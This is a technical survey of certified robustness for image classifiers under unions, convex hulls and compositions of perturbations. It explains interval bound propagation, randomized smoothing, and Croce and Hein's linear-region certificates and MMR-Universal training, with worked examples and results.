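# Certified robustness against several kinds of perturbation: unions and compositions

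## What is certified: one ball, a union of balls, or several changes at once

An image classifier takes an image, stored as a list of d numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Modern classifiers are accurate on ordinary test images, but someone with access to the network can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for people to notice that changes the predicted label. Research on certified robustness tries to rule out such perturbations by proof. For a given image and set of changes, a certificate is a proof that the classifier returns the same label for every change in the set. Most certificates cover one kind of change, but an attacker may choose whichever kind works best on a given image or apply several kinds to the same image. These two cases need different proofs.

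### Balls around an image

A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make. The most common one is a ball, which contains every image x + δ whose difference δ from the original x has size at most ε, the attacker's budget. Which images the ball contains depends on the norm used to measure size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one number.

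Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps of brightness. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 steps at once, which looks like faint noise over the whole picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ℓ1 budget of 1.0 also allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, but only about 25 steps to each of ten pixels, or a quarter of a step to each of a thousand. The ℓ1 attacker does best by concentrating on a few pixels, and the ℓ∞ attacker by changing all of them.

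### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Testing a classifier's robustness with an attack takes less compute than certifying it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) ran PGD on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with 200 steps, 10 random restarts and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The worst image PGD found was still classified as an eight, but exhaustive search of the same ball found one that the network classified as a two.

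The problem gets worse when the attack differs in kind from the attacks used in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested a network trained on ℓ∞-attacked images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training on attacked inputs, called adversarial training, gives measured robustness but no proof. The network kept 66.9% accuracy under a gradient-based ℓ1 attack, but only 15.0% under an ℓ1 attack that had the same budget and didn't use gradients. They traced the gap to the first layer, which had learned to ignore a pixel until its value passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so the gradient there is also zero and doesn't show a gradient-based attack that pushing a few pixels past the threshold would work.

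Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists, but they are too slow for large networks. Scalable methods either prove that no harmful change exists or give no answer, and they may give no answer even when no harmful change exists. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate exists, is therefore a lower bound on true robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked an MNIST network that had been adversarially trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, and raised its error to only 4.9%. Their verifiers could not certify all three balls for any of the 1,000 test digits, so the true error could be anywhere from 4.9% to 100%.

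### When one ball contains another

Having two norms in a threat model does not always make it harder. For p smaller than q, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p−1/q)·‖δ‖_q.

The left side is an equality when δ touches one pixel value, and the right side when δ moves all d values by the same amount. It follows that the ℓp ball lies inside the ℓq ball whenever ε_p ≤ ε_q, and that the ℓq ball lies inside the ℓp ball whenever ε_p ≥ d^(1/p−1/q)·ε_q. In both cases the union of the two is simply the larger ball, and one ordinary certificate covers everything. The interesting case is the one in between:

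ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p−1/q)·ε_q.

Here each ball sticks out of the other. Take CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images, for which d is 3,072. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an ℓ2 ball is neither inside nor outside as long as its radius lies between 0.031 and 1.74. The budgets that researchers use fall well within such ranges. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, for instance, trained against radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, and no ball in that trio contains another. (Their 47.0% accuracy against the union is a figure under attack, not a certified one.)

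The parts of each ball that lie outside the other matter in practice. Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks for four image datasets. None of the adversarial images that an ℓ1 attack found lay in the ℓ∞ ball, and none that an ℓ∞ attack found lay in the ℓ1 ball.

### Union, hull, sum and composition

Let A and B be two balls of changes, both centred on "no change". An attacker who may use A and B can have one of four amounts of freedom.

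Under the union threat model, A ∪ B, the attacker picks one perturbation type for each image and uses that type's full budget. The convex hull of the union is the smallest convex set that contains both balls. It consists of all mixtures λa + (1−λ)b with a in A, b in B and λ between 0 and 1, so the attacker splits one budget between the two types. The sum consists of all a + b, so the attacker uses both full budgets on the same image. Each set contains the one before it, and the sum reaches at most twice as far as the hull, because a + b is twice the equal mixture of a and b.

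A linear classifier in two dimensions shows how these guarantees differ. Suppose it computes 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ + b and returns the label "yes" when the result, called the margin, is positive. For our input, the margin is 1.0. An ℓ2 change of length ε can lower it by at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can lower it by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Suppose the attacker has either an ℓ2 budget of 0.7 or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Neither ball contains the other, because the corners of the square lie 0.707 from its centre, slightly outside the circle, while the circle extends to 0.7 along the axes, where the square stops at 0.5.

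The ℓ2 attacker can reduce the margin by at most 0.7, and the ℓ∞ attacker by at most 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Either attack alone leaves a margin of at least 0.3, so the union is safe. The hull is also safe, because a mixture reduces the margin by at most λ·0.7 + (1−λ)·0.7 = 0.7. The sum is not safe, because the worst ℓ2 change, (−0.42, −0.56), and the worst ℓ∞ change, (−0.5, −0.5), together reduce the margin by 1.4, to −0.4, which flips the answer. Both separate guarantees are true, but this failure can't be inferred from them.

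If a classifier is linear, a certificate for two balls also covers their convex hull, because when both balls lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does everything between them. Croce and Hein use this property, inside regions where a network is linear, to derive guarantees for the norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. A curved boundary can cut into the hull without touching either ball. Tramèr and Boneh construct a data distribution on which a non-linear classifier can withstand the union of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, but no classifier can withstand an attacker who mixes them. Mixing mattered less on real images. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on both types of perturbation, had 61.1% accuracy against the union and 58.0% against mixtures, which they do not consider a real difference.

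The fourth set covers changes that one cannot describe as adding a small δ, such as turning the image or making it brighter. A composition is a threat model in which the attacker applies several types of change to the same input, each within its own budget. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, formalise it as a chain

x → A₁(x; δ₁) → A₂(·; δ₂) → … → A_n(·; δ_n),

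where each A_k is one transformation (hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation or ℓ∞ noise) and each δ_k is confined to its own interval. With two kinds of added noise, the composition is just the sum from above. With other transformations the order starts to matter. Raising the contrast by a factor of 1.2 and then adding 0.1 of brightness turns a pixel value v into 1.2v + 0.1, and the reverse order gives 1.2v + 0.12. Hsiung and colleagues let the attacker search for the best order as well, and this raised the attack's success rate over a random order by 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on average.

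Compositions of this sort also lower accuracy more than mixtures of norms do. Tramèr and Boneh combined ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and translations, and proved that the mixture is strictly stronger than the union for linear classifiers on a simple distribution. In their experiments, accuracy fell from 83.8% against the union to 62.6% against the mixture on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Their attacker had to split one budget between the two kinds of perturbation, so an attacker with both budgets in full is at least as strong.

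### Two ways to compute a certificate

Most of the methods for several perturbations build on one of two techniques for a single ball.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes a box through the network. For every neuron it keeps a lower bound and an upper bound that hold for all inputs in the threat model. At the input of an ℓ∞ ball these are x − ε and x + ε. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b, Gowal and colleagues write the box as a midpoint μ and a radius r, and compute

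μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values by 0, one applies the function to both bounds. At the output each class has a score with a lower and an upper bound. If the lower bound of the true class exceeds the upper bounds of all other classes, the input is certified. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

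On the linear example with the ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, IBP gives r′ = 0.6·0.5 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.7, the exact answer. For the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.7, IBP must first enclose the circle in a square of radius 0.7. It then gives a possible loss of 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, where the true worst case is 0.7. The certificate narrowly holds, but at an ℓ2 budget of 0.75 it would fail even though the input is safe. Depth also loosens the bounds, because separate intervals don't capture how neurons vary together. If two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1. The bounds are often useless on networks trained without regard to them. Certified training tightens them by training the network on a bound (or near-bound) of its worst-case loss.

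Randomized smoothing leaves the network f alone and builds a new classifier g around it. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x many times and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose that f returns the top label with probability p_A above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns the same label for every change with ℓ2 norm below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

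where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64; with p_A = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The proof uses only the probability p_A that f returns the top label when the noise is centred on x, so it must cover the worst function with that probability. If an attacker moves the centre by δ, the top label's probability falls most for a function with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < R. The linear example already has a flat boundary, so the formula gives the true distance to the boundary, 1.0, for any σ.

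Smoothing scales to networks of any size and design, and Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Their certificates cover the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier f. Nobody can exactly compute p_A, the probability that a neural network f returns the top class under noise, so they estimated a lower bound for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The certificates are therefore probabilistic, and in their experiments each had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

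When a guarantee must cover several perturbation types, its shape matters as much as its size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if only f's class probabilities are known, no set larger than this ℓ2 ball can be certified. The largest cube inside the ball gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of radius R/√d, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, a little over two brightness steps.

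### From single certificates to unions and compositions

A union certificate requires no new mathematics, because the label stays the same under every change in A ∪ B exactly when it stays the same under every change in A and every change in B. One can certify each type of change with whatever method suits it, and the input is certified for the union if every attempt succeeds. Union certified accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified for every type in the union.

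An image that fails for one type fails for the union, so union certified accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-type accuracy. It can be much lower if different images fail for different types. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, report both kinds of figure for CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1. Their best network trained from scratch for several norms reaches 34.2%, 28.1% and 32.0% on the three types and 26.3% on the union, so nearly every image certified for ℓ2 was also certified for the other two. A network trained for ℓ2 alone reaches 0.0%, 56.5% and 75.8%, an average of 44.1%, but its union certified accuracy is zero. Union certified accuracy is the relevant measure if the attacker can choose the perturbation type.

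The rule applies only if all the certificates are about the same classifier. Smoothing can break this condition when each norm uses a different noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) use uniform noise to certify ℓ1 and Gaussian noise to certify ℓ2. Each noise defines its own smoothed classifier, so they need an extra rule to merge the two into one.

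Certifying each perturbation separately does not certify their composition, even for a single fixed classifier. Consider an attacker who first rotates an image x by an angle θ of at most 10 degrees and then adds noise δ with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. A rotation certificate covers every allowed θ with δ = 0, and a noise certificate covers every allowed δ with θ = 0. Neither covers the pairs in which both are nonzero, which the attacker may also choose. Covering those pairs requires showing that the label holds throughout the noise ball around each of the infinitely many rotated images. Enclosing all these images in one larger ℓ∞ ball does not help much, because a rotation of a few degrees can change a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white, and a ball large enough to include that change includes nearly any image.

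## Guarantees for every ℓp norm from an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ guarantee

Certifying a union takes one certificate per perturbation type, which is a problem when the union contains a ball for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, because there are infinitely many such norms. In 2019 Croce and Hein proved that an ℓ1 guarantee and an ℓ∞ guarantee together imply one for every norm in between, so two certificates are enough. The implied guarantee is small for a general classifier and, at the budgets they used, about three times larger for one that is linear around the image. They therefore trained networks to be linear over a wider neighbourhood of each training image, and obtained the first networks with useful certificates for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at once.

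### ReLU networks are linear in pieces

Each hidden neuron of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU, which multiplies a positive result by 1 and a negative one by 0. If we change an image x so little that no neuron's result changes sign, each ReLU multiplies by the same number as it did for x. The network then only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds constants, so it computes a single affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant.

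The input to neuron j at every image z near x is V_j·z + a_j, where the vector V_j and the number a_j depend only on which neurons are active at x. The neuron switches on or off where this input equals 0, which happens on a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a flat surface. The images on which every neuron is in the same state as on x therefore form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. This polytope is the linear region of x, and each of its faces lies on one neuron's hyperplane.

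The ℓp distance from x to the hyperplane of neuron j is

|V_j·x + a_j| / ‖V_j‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

because a change of ℓp size t can move V_j·x by at most t·‖V_j‖_q, and some change of that size does so. For p equal to 1, 2 and ∞, q is ∞, 2 and 1. The same formula gives the distance to a decision plane, where the score of the true class equals the score of another class. One divides the gap between the two scores by the q-norm of the difference between their weight vectors.

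Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned these distances into a certificate for a single norm. If the nearest face is closer than the nearest decision plane, no perturbation up to the distance to the face can change the label, because the network is linear within that distance and every decision plane is farther away. Otherwise, the distance to the nearest decision plane is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

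In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the margin was 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ + b and equaled 1.0 at our input. Suppose this formula now holds only inside the linear region, and the nearest face belongs to a neuron with input 0.8·x₁ − 0.6·x₂ + a, which equals 0.7 at our input. The distances are as follows.

| Distance to | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision plane | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
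| Nearest face | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The face is closer in every norm, so the certified radii are 0.875, 0.7 and 0.5. The true distance to a change of label may be larger, but this method can't certify a larger radius because the margin formula may be different on the other side of the face.

### The largest ball inside the union

Suppose we know only the ℓ1 radius ε₁ and the ℓ∞ radius ε∞, and neither ball contains the other, so ε∞ < ε₁ < d·ε∞. Any change inside either ball is safe, so the guarantee for another norm ℓp is the smallest ℓp norm of any change outside both balls.

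A change outside both balls has at least one entry above ε∞, and its entries add up to more than ε₁ in absolute value. The smallest such change has one entry of size ε∞ and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 entries, because an even spread has the smallest ℓp norm for a given sum. Making the large entry larger still would allow the others to shrink, but it would raise the norm overall, since the large entry already exceeds the others. Croce and Hein's formula for the radius follows directly:

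(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

This holds for any classifier, but it adds little to what the standard inequalities between norms already give. For the MNIST budgets (ε₁ = 1, ε∞ = 0.1, d = 784), the ℓ∞ ball alone contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, and the union contains one of radius 0.105. The gain is small because there are so many pixels. The smallest change outside both balls has one entry of 0.1 and 783 entries of about 0.00115, which add little to its Euclidean length.

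### The largest ball inside the convex hull

An affine classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on their convex hull. A change lies outside the hull exactly when some flat boundary separates it from both balls. One can therefore find the size of the smallest change outside the hull by computing how close the boundary of an affine classifier can come to x when the classifier is robust on both balls.

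Scale the classifier so that its margin at x is 1, and call its weight vector v. An ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by ε₁·‖v‖∞. Withstanding this attack means that no weight exceeds 1/ε₁. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel by ε∞ and lowers the margin by ε∞·‖v‖₁, so the weights may add up to at most 1/ε∞. (Both statements are about absolute values.)

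The ℓp distance to the boundary is 1/‖v‖_q, which is smallest when ‖v‖_q is largest. For q > 1, concentrating a fixed sum on fewer weights raises the q-norm. The worst classifier therefore has as many weights as possible at the cap of 1/ε₁, one more weight with whatever remains of the sum, and zeros elsewhere. The cap fits into the sum k times, where k is ε₁/ε∞ rounded down, and the remainder is α/ε₁, where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. This gives ‖v‖_q = (k + α^q)^(1/q)/ε₁, and since k = ε₁/ε∞ − α, the radius is

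ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).

Croce and Hein's own proof uses the faces of the hull. They determine which corners of the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ cube can share a face, show that the hyperplane through these corners has the weights above, and compute its distance from the centre.

On MNIST, ε₁/ε∞ is 10, so the worst classifier has ten weights of size 1. Its boundary is 1/√10 = 0.316 away in ℓ2, and the nearest point on it changes ten pixels by 0.1 each. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the ℓ2 radius is √(ε₁·ε∞), and otherwise it is very close to that. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. The table gives the largest ℓ2 radius each argument yields for Croce and Hein's budgets and for the larger budgets common in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

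| Budgets | Norm inequalities | Union | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε₁ = 1, ε∞ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10, ε₁ = 2, ε∞ = 2/255 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10, ε₁ = 12, ε∞ = 8/255 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.614 |

The hull's advantage is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ is about √d, where it reaches a factor of 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10. This maximum grows roughly as the fourth root of d.

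### Where the hull may be used

The extra radius depends on the shape of the decision boundary. The smallest MNIST change outside the union changes one pixel by 0.1 and all others by 0.00115, which equals a mixture that uses about 10% of the ℓ1 budget and 1% of the ℓ∞ budget. An affine classifier that withstands attacks using either full budget can't fail on this mixture, but a network with a curved boundary can.

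Inside a linear region, the decision boundary is made of planes. If neither ball is cut by a face of the region or by a decision plane, both balls lie on the same side of it, and so does their hull. Croce and Hein's theorem therefore computes, for each of ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the smaller of the distance to the nearest face and the distance to the nearest decision plane, and uses the two results in the hull formula in place of ε₁ and ε∞. In the two-dimensional example, these are 0.875 and 0.5. Their ratio is 1.75, so α is 0.75, and the ℓ2 guarantee is 0.875/√(1 + 0.5625) = 0.7. This is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the face, whereas the union formula would give 0.625.

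The theorem works only with distances measured in this way. If another verifier proves an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball safe, and these balls extend over many linear regions, the guarantee for other norms is only the union radius.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, conjectured that the hull formula holds approximately for ordinary ReLU networks, and tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that they fine-tuned on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. They varied the two budgets while holding their product fixed, so the hull formula always predicted an ℓ2 radius of about 0.61, while the union formula's prediction ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Robustness to ℓ2 attacks was similar for every pair of budgets, as the hull formula predicts. Because this evidence comes from attacks, it doesn't certify any single image.

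### Training for wide linear regions

On normally trained networks the linear regions are so small that the certificates mean little. Croce and colleagues had already dealt with this for a single norm by adding a penalty to the training loss, the maximum margin regularizer (MMR). Croce and Hein extended it to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together under the name MMR-Universal. Let B₁(i) and B∞(i) be the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from a training image to the i-th nearest face hyperplane, let D₁(i) and D∞(i) be the distances to the i-th nearest decision plane, and let K be the number of classes. The penalty is

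(1/k_B)·Σ [λ₁·max(0, 1 − B₁(i)/γ₁) + λ∞·max(0, 1 − B∞(i)/γ∞)], summed over i = 1, …, k_B,

plus

(1/(K−1))·Σ [λ₁·max(0, 1 − D₁(i)/γ₁) + λ∞·max(0, 1 − D∞(i)/γ∞)], summed over i = 1, …, K−1.

Each max(0, ·) term is zero when the hyperplane is at least γ away and rises to 1 as the distance shrinks to zero. The face terms widen the linear region until it holds an ℓ1 ball of radius γ₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius γ∞. The decision terms push the decision planes out to the same distances. If the network misclassifies the image, at least one decision distance is negative and its term exceeds 1, so the penalty also pushes towards correct classification. The weights λ₁ and λ∞ balance the two norms against each other and the ordinary classification loss. The penalty has no ℓ2 term because the hull formula already converts wide ℓ1 and ℓ∞ margins into margins for the norms in between.

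Croce and Hein chose the settings by grid search. The best γ values were usually one to two times the radius they wanted to certify, and λ∞ was between 4 and 13 times λ₁. During training, they reduced k_B, the number of faces in the penalty, from 20% to 5% of the number of hidden neurons. The certificate depends only on the nearest face, but penalising many faces widens the regions faster and also affects neighbouring regions.

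Croce and colleagues had tested whether the face terms are necessary by training single-norm networks without them. On a fully connected MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average ℓ2 change an attack needed was 1.69 with or without the face terms, but the average radius a verifier could certify was 0.69 with them and 0.35 without. Moving the decision boundary away therefore made the networks hard to attack without making them easy to certify.

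### Certifying the trained networks

The linear-region certificate is easy to build into training, but for the single-norm networks it was slightly weaker than existing verifiers. The condition under which it gives the exact distance held for 99.97% of test images on one fully connected traffic-sign network, but for at most 0.09% on any of the convolutional networks. Croce and Hein therefore used two other verifiers for their final results.

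Wong and Kolter published one of them in 2018. It replaces every ReLU that might switch within the ball with a convex set containing all its possible inputs and outputs. Finding the worst case after this enlargement is a convex optimisation problem, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid bound. The method works for every ℓp norm, but it is not exact.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's verifier (2019) represents the ReLUs exactly, with an on/off variable for each neuron that a perturbation might switch, and passes the mixed-integer program to a solver. With enough time the solver always finds the true answer, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of such neurons. Croce and Hein stopped it after 120 seconds per image. They used it only for ℓ∞, because the preprocessing that makes it practical doesn't work well for the other norms.

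The face terms push the hyperplanes outwards, so fewer neurons can switch inside the ball, which helps both verifiers. Croce and colleagues ran the mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. On an ordinarily trained network, it took almost 2,000 minutes and certified 1% of the images. On networks trained with the single-norm penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

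The published numbers come from verifiers that certify three specific balls separately, without using the hull theorem. For an MNIST image that passes all three checks, the proven ℓ3 radius is about 0.122, the smallest ℓ3 norm of any perturbation outside all three balls. The hull formula would give 0.215 from the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls alone, but only if those two balls lay inside one linear region.

### What the certificates covered

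Croce and Hein trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format), German Traffic Signs and CIFAR-10. They measured clean error, the error on unmodified images, on the full test set. On the first 1,000 test images they bounded the robust error, the share of images that the network gets wrong when an attacker may use any change in the union of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Attacks give the lower bound, and 100% minus the union certified accuracy is the upper bound.

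For comparison, they evaluated ten other networks per dataset. These used ordinary training, adversarial training for one norm or for all three, Wong and Kolter's certified training for one norm, or the single-norm penalty with or without adversarial training. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset (ε₁, ε₂, ε∞) | Clean error | Error under attack | Upper bound on robust error | Best upper bound among the other ten |
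|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1, 0.3, 0.1) | 3.04 | 12.4 | 20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (1, 0.3, 0.1) | 18.57 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs (3, 0.2, 4/255) | 15.98 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (2, 0.1, 2/255) | 46.96 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 98.0 |

Of the 40 comparison results, 37 had an upper bound of 98% or more. Some of those networks were easy to attack. For instance, Wong and Kolter's ℓ∞ training on traffic signs gave a network on which ℓ1 attacks succeeded for 87.8% of the images. Others may have been robust but could not be certified. The same training on MNIST gave a network with an error of only 4.8% under all attacks together, yet the verifier could not certify the ℓ1 ball for a single image. On traffic signs, MMR-Universal's upper bound of 52.4% was lower than the error under attack of nine of the ten comparison networks, which proves its advantage over those nine. The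 exception was the network with adversarial training for all three norms.

The gap between attack and certificate was below one percentage point on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 but 8.4 points on MNIST. The MNIST gap came from the ℓ1 ball, where attacks broke 6.4% of the images and the verifier left 20.8% uncertified. For ℓ∞, the exact solver closed the gap, with both figures at 12.4%.

Adversarial training for all three norms did better than MMR-Universal against attacks. On CIFAR-10 it had a clean error of 35.41% and an error under attack of 57.1%, both lower than MMR-Universal's, but its certified upper bound on robust error was 100%. Ordinary training had a clean error of 23.29%, about half of MMR-Universal's. The next section discusses this kind of loss of accuracy.

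Croce and Hein also tested whether widening the regions for one norm was enough if they used adversarial training for the other. On MNIST they combined the ℓ1 penalty with ℓ∞ attacks, and the ℓ∞ penalty with ℓ1 attacks. In both cases, Wong and Kolter's verifier certified no images for the norm used only in the attacks.

### Why the method stayed small

These scores date from 2019 and come from networks with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The budgets were also small. The ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 was 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 that later work usually uses. Croce and Hein themselves wrote in their 2021 paper that the approach works only for small architectures and relatively small radii.

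One reason is that a larger network has more hidden neurons, and each neuron adds a hyperplane that training has to keep away from every image. For a single image, the vectors V_j form a table with one row per hidden neuron and one column per pixel value, so the table grows with the product of the number of neurons and the number of pixel values. The goal also conflicts with accuracy, because a network that is linear over a wide neighbourhood of every training image loses some of the flexibility that makes large networks accurate.

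Croce and Hein tried a larger architecture and reported no significant improvement. The comparison is not quite fair to the larger network, because exact ℓ∞ verification required too much computation at that size and they used only Wong and Kolter's looser bounds. Its upper bound for the union on CIFAR-10 was 69.9%, against 64.6% for the small network. For ℓ1 on MNIST, where both networks had the same verifier, the larger one lowered the upper bound from 20.8% to 11.2%. The extra capacity may therefore have helped more than the union figures suggest, but it also increased the computation needed for verification.

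No later work appears to have scaled the linear-region certificate itself. Croce and Hein's 2021 method uses the same geometry but does not certify robustness. It alternates between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks during adversarial training and relies on the hull argument for ℓ2. After one epoch of fine-tuning with this method, ImageNet networks reached 21.7% to 26.7% accuracy under attack against the union.

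Deterministic certified training mostly dealt with a single norm. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for such training, covers only ℓ∞, arguing that bound propagation is difficult for other norms and that verifiers for them don't scale. One ℓ2 verifier it cites was run on networks with 192 hidden neurons, while the library's standard network has more than 10 million parameters. Jiang and colleagues later trained a seven-layer network of this type for several norms, on datasets up to TinyImageNet, by propagating boxes rather than measuring linear regions. They call theirs the first deterministic framework for multi-norm certified robustness, but the 2019 networks also had deterministic certificates.

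*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses a form of smoothing to obtain deterministic certificates on ImageNet for p below 1, where the ℓp balls are not convex.

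## Why protection against one perturbation can cost protection against another

Making a classifier robust to a single perturbation type usually lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. Making it robust to a union of types involves a further tradeoff, because the features that help it resist one type can be the ones that another type changes most easily.

### Strong and weak features

As in the hull argument, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε·‖w‖₁, where w is the list of weights, and an ℓ1 attacker can lower it by ε·‖w‖∞, which depends only on the largest weight. To withstand ℓ∞ attacks, a classifier should therefore rely on a few strong features, which give a large margin for a small total weight, while to withstand ℓ1 attacks it should spread its weight over many features, even weak ones, to keep the largest weight small.

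Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the input has one strong feature equal to y and 100 weak features equal to 0.2·y. A linear classifier whose weights add up to 1 puts weight a on the strong feature and divides the rest evenly among the weak ones. Its margin is a + 0.2·(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.8a. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.3 whatever a is, so a must be above 0.125. If the strong feature has the largest weight, an ℓ1 attacker with budget ε₁ lowers the margin by ε₁·a, so when ε₁ is greater than 1, a must also be below 0.2/(ε₁ − 0.8).

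With ε₁ = 1.5, any a between 0.125 and 0.286 works. At a = 0.2, for example, the margin is 0.36 and each attack lowers it by 0.30. With ε₁ = 3, withstanding the ℓ1 attack requires a below 0.091, but withstanding the other attack still requires a above 0.125, so no linear classifier withstands both. Dividing the weight unevenly among the weak features would not help. A linear classifier can withstand both attacks only if ε₁ is below 2.4.

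A non-linear classifier can withstand both attacks even at ε₁ = 3. One such classifier returns the sign of the sum of the weak features if that sum is at least 15 in absolute value, and the sign of the strong feature otherwise. On an unmodified input, the weak features add up to 20·y. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 3 can only reduce this to 17·y, so the answer stays correct. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push the sum no further than −10·y, where the classifier uses the strong feature, whose sign this attacker cannot change.

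### When no classifier can withstand both

If the ℓ∞ budget rises to 0.4 and the ℓ1 budget is 2, the ℓ∞ attacker can change every weak feature of a positive input from 0.2 to −0.2, and the ℓ1 attacker can change the strong feature of a negative input from −1 to 1. Both attacks produce the same input, with a strong feature of 1 and weak features of −0.2. Any label a classifier gives this input is wrong for one of the two originals, so no classifier can withstand the union of the two attacks.

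Tramèr and Boneh prove the same for noisy features. In their data model, taken from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature equals the label y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. With α = 2 and d = 3,072, η is 0.036, so a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sign of the sum of all d matches the label 97.7% of the time.

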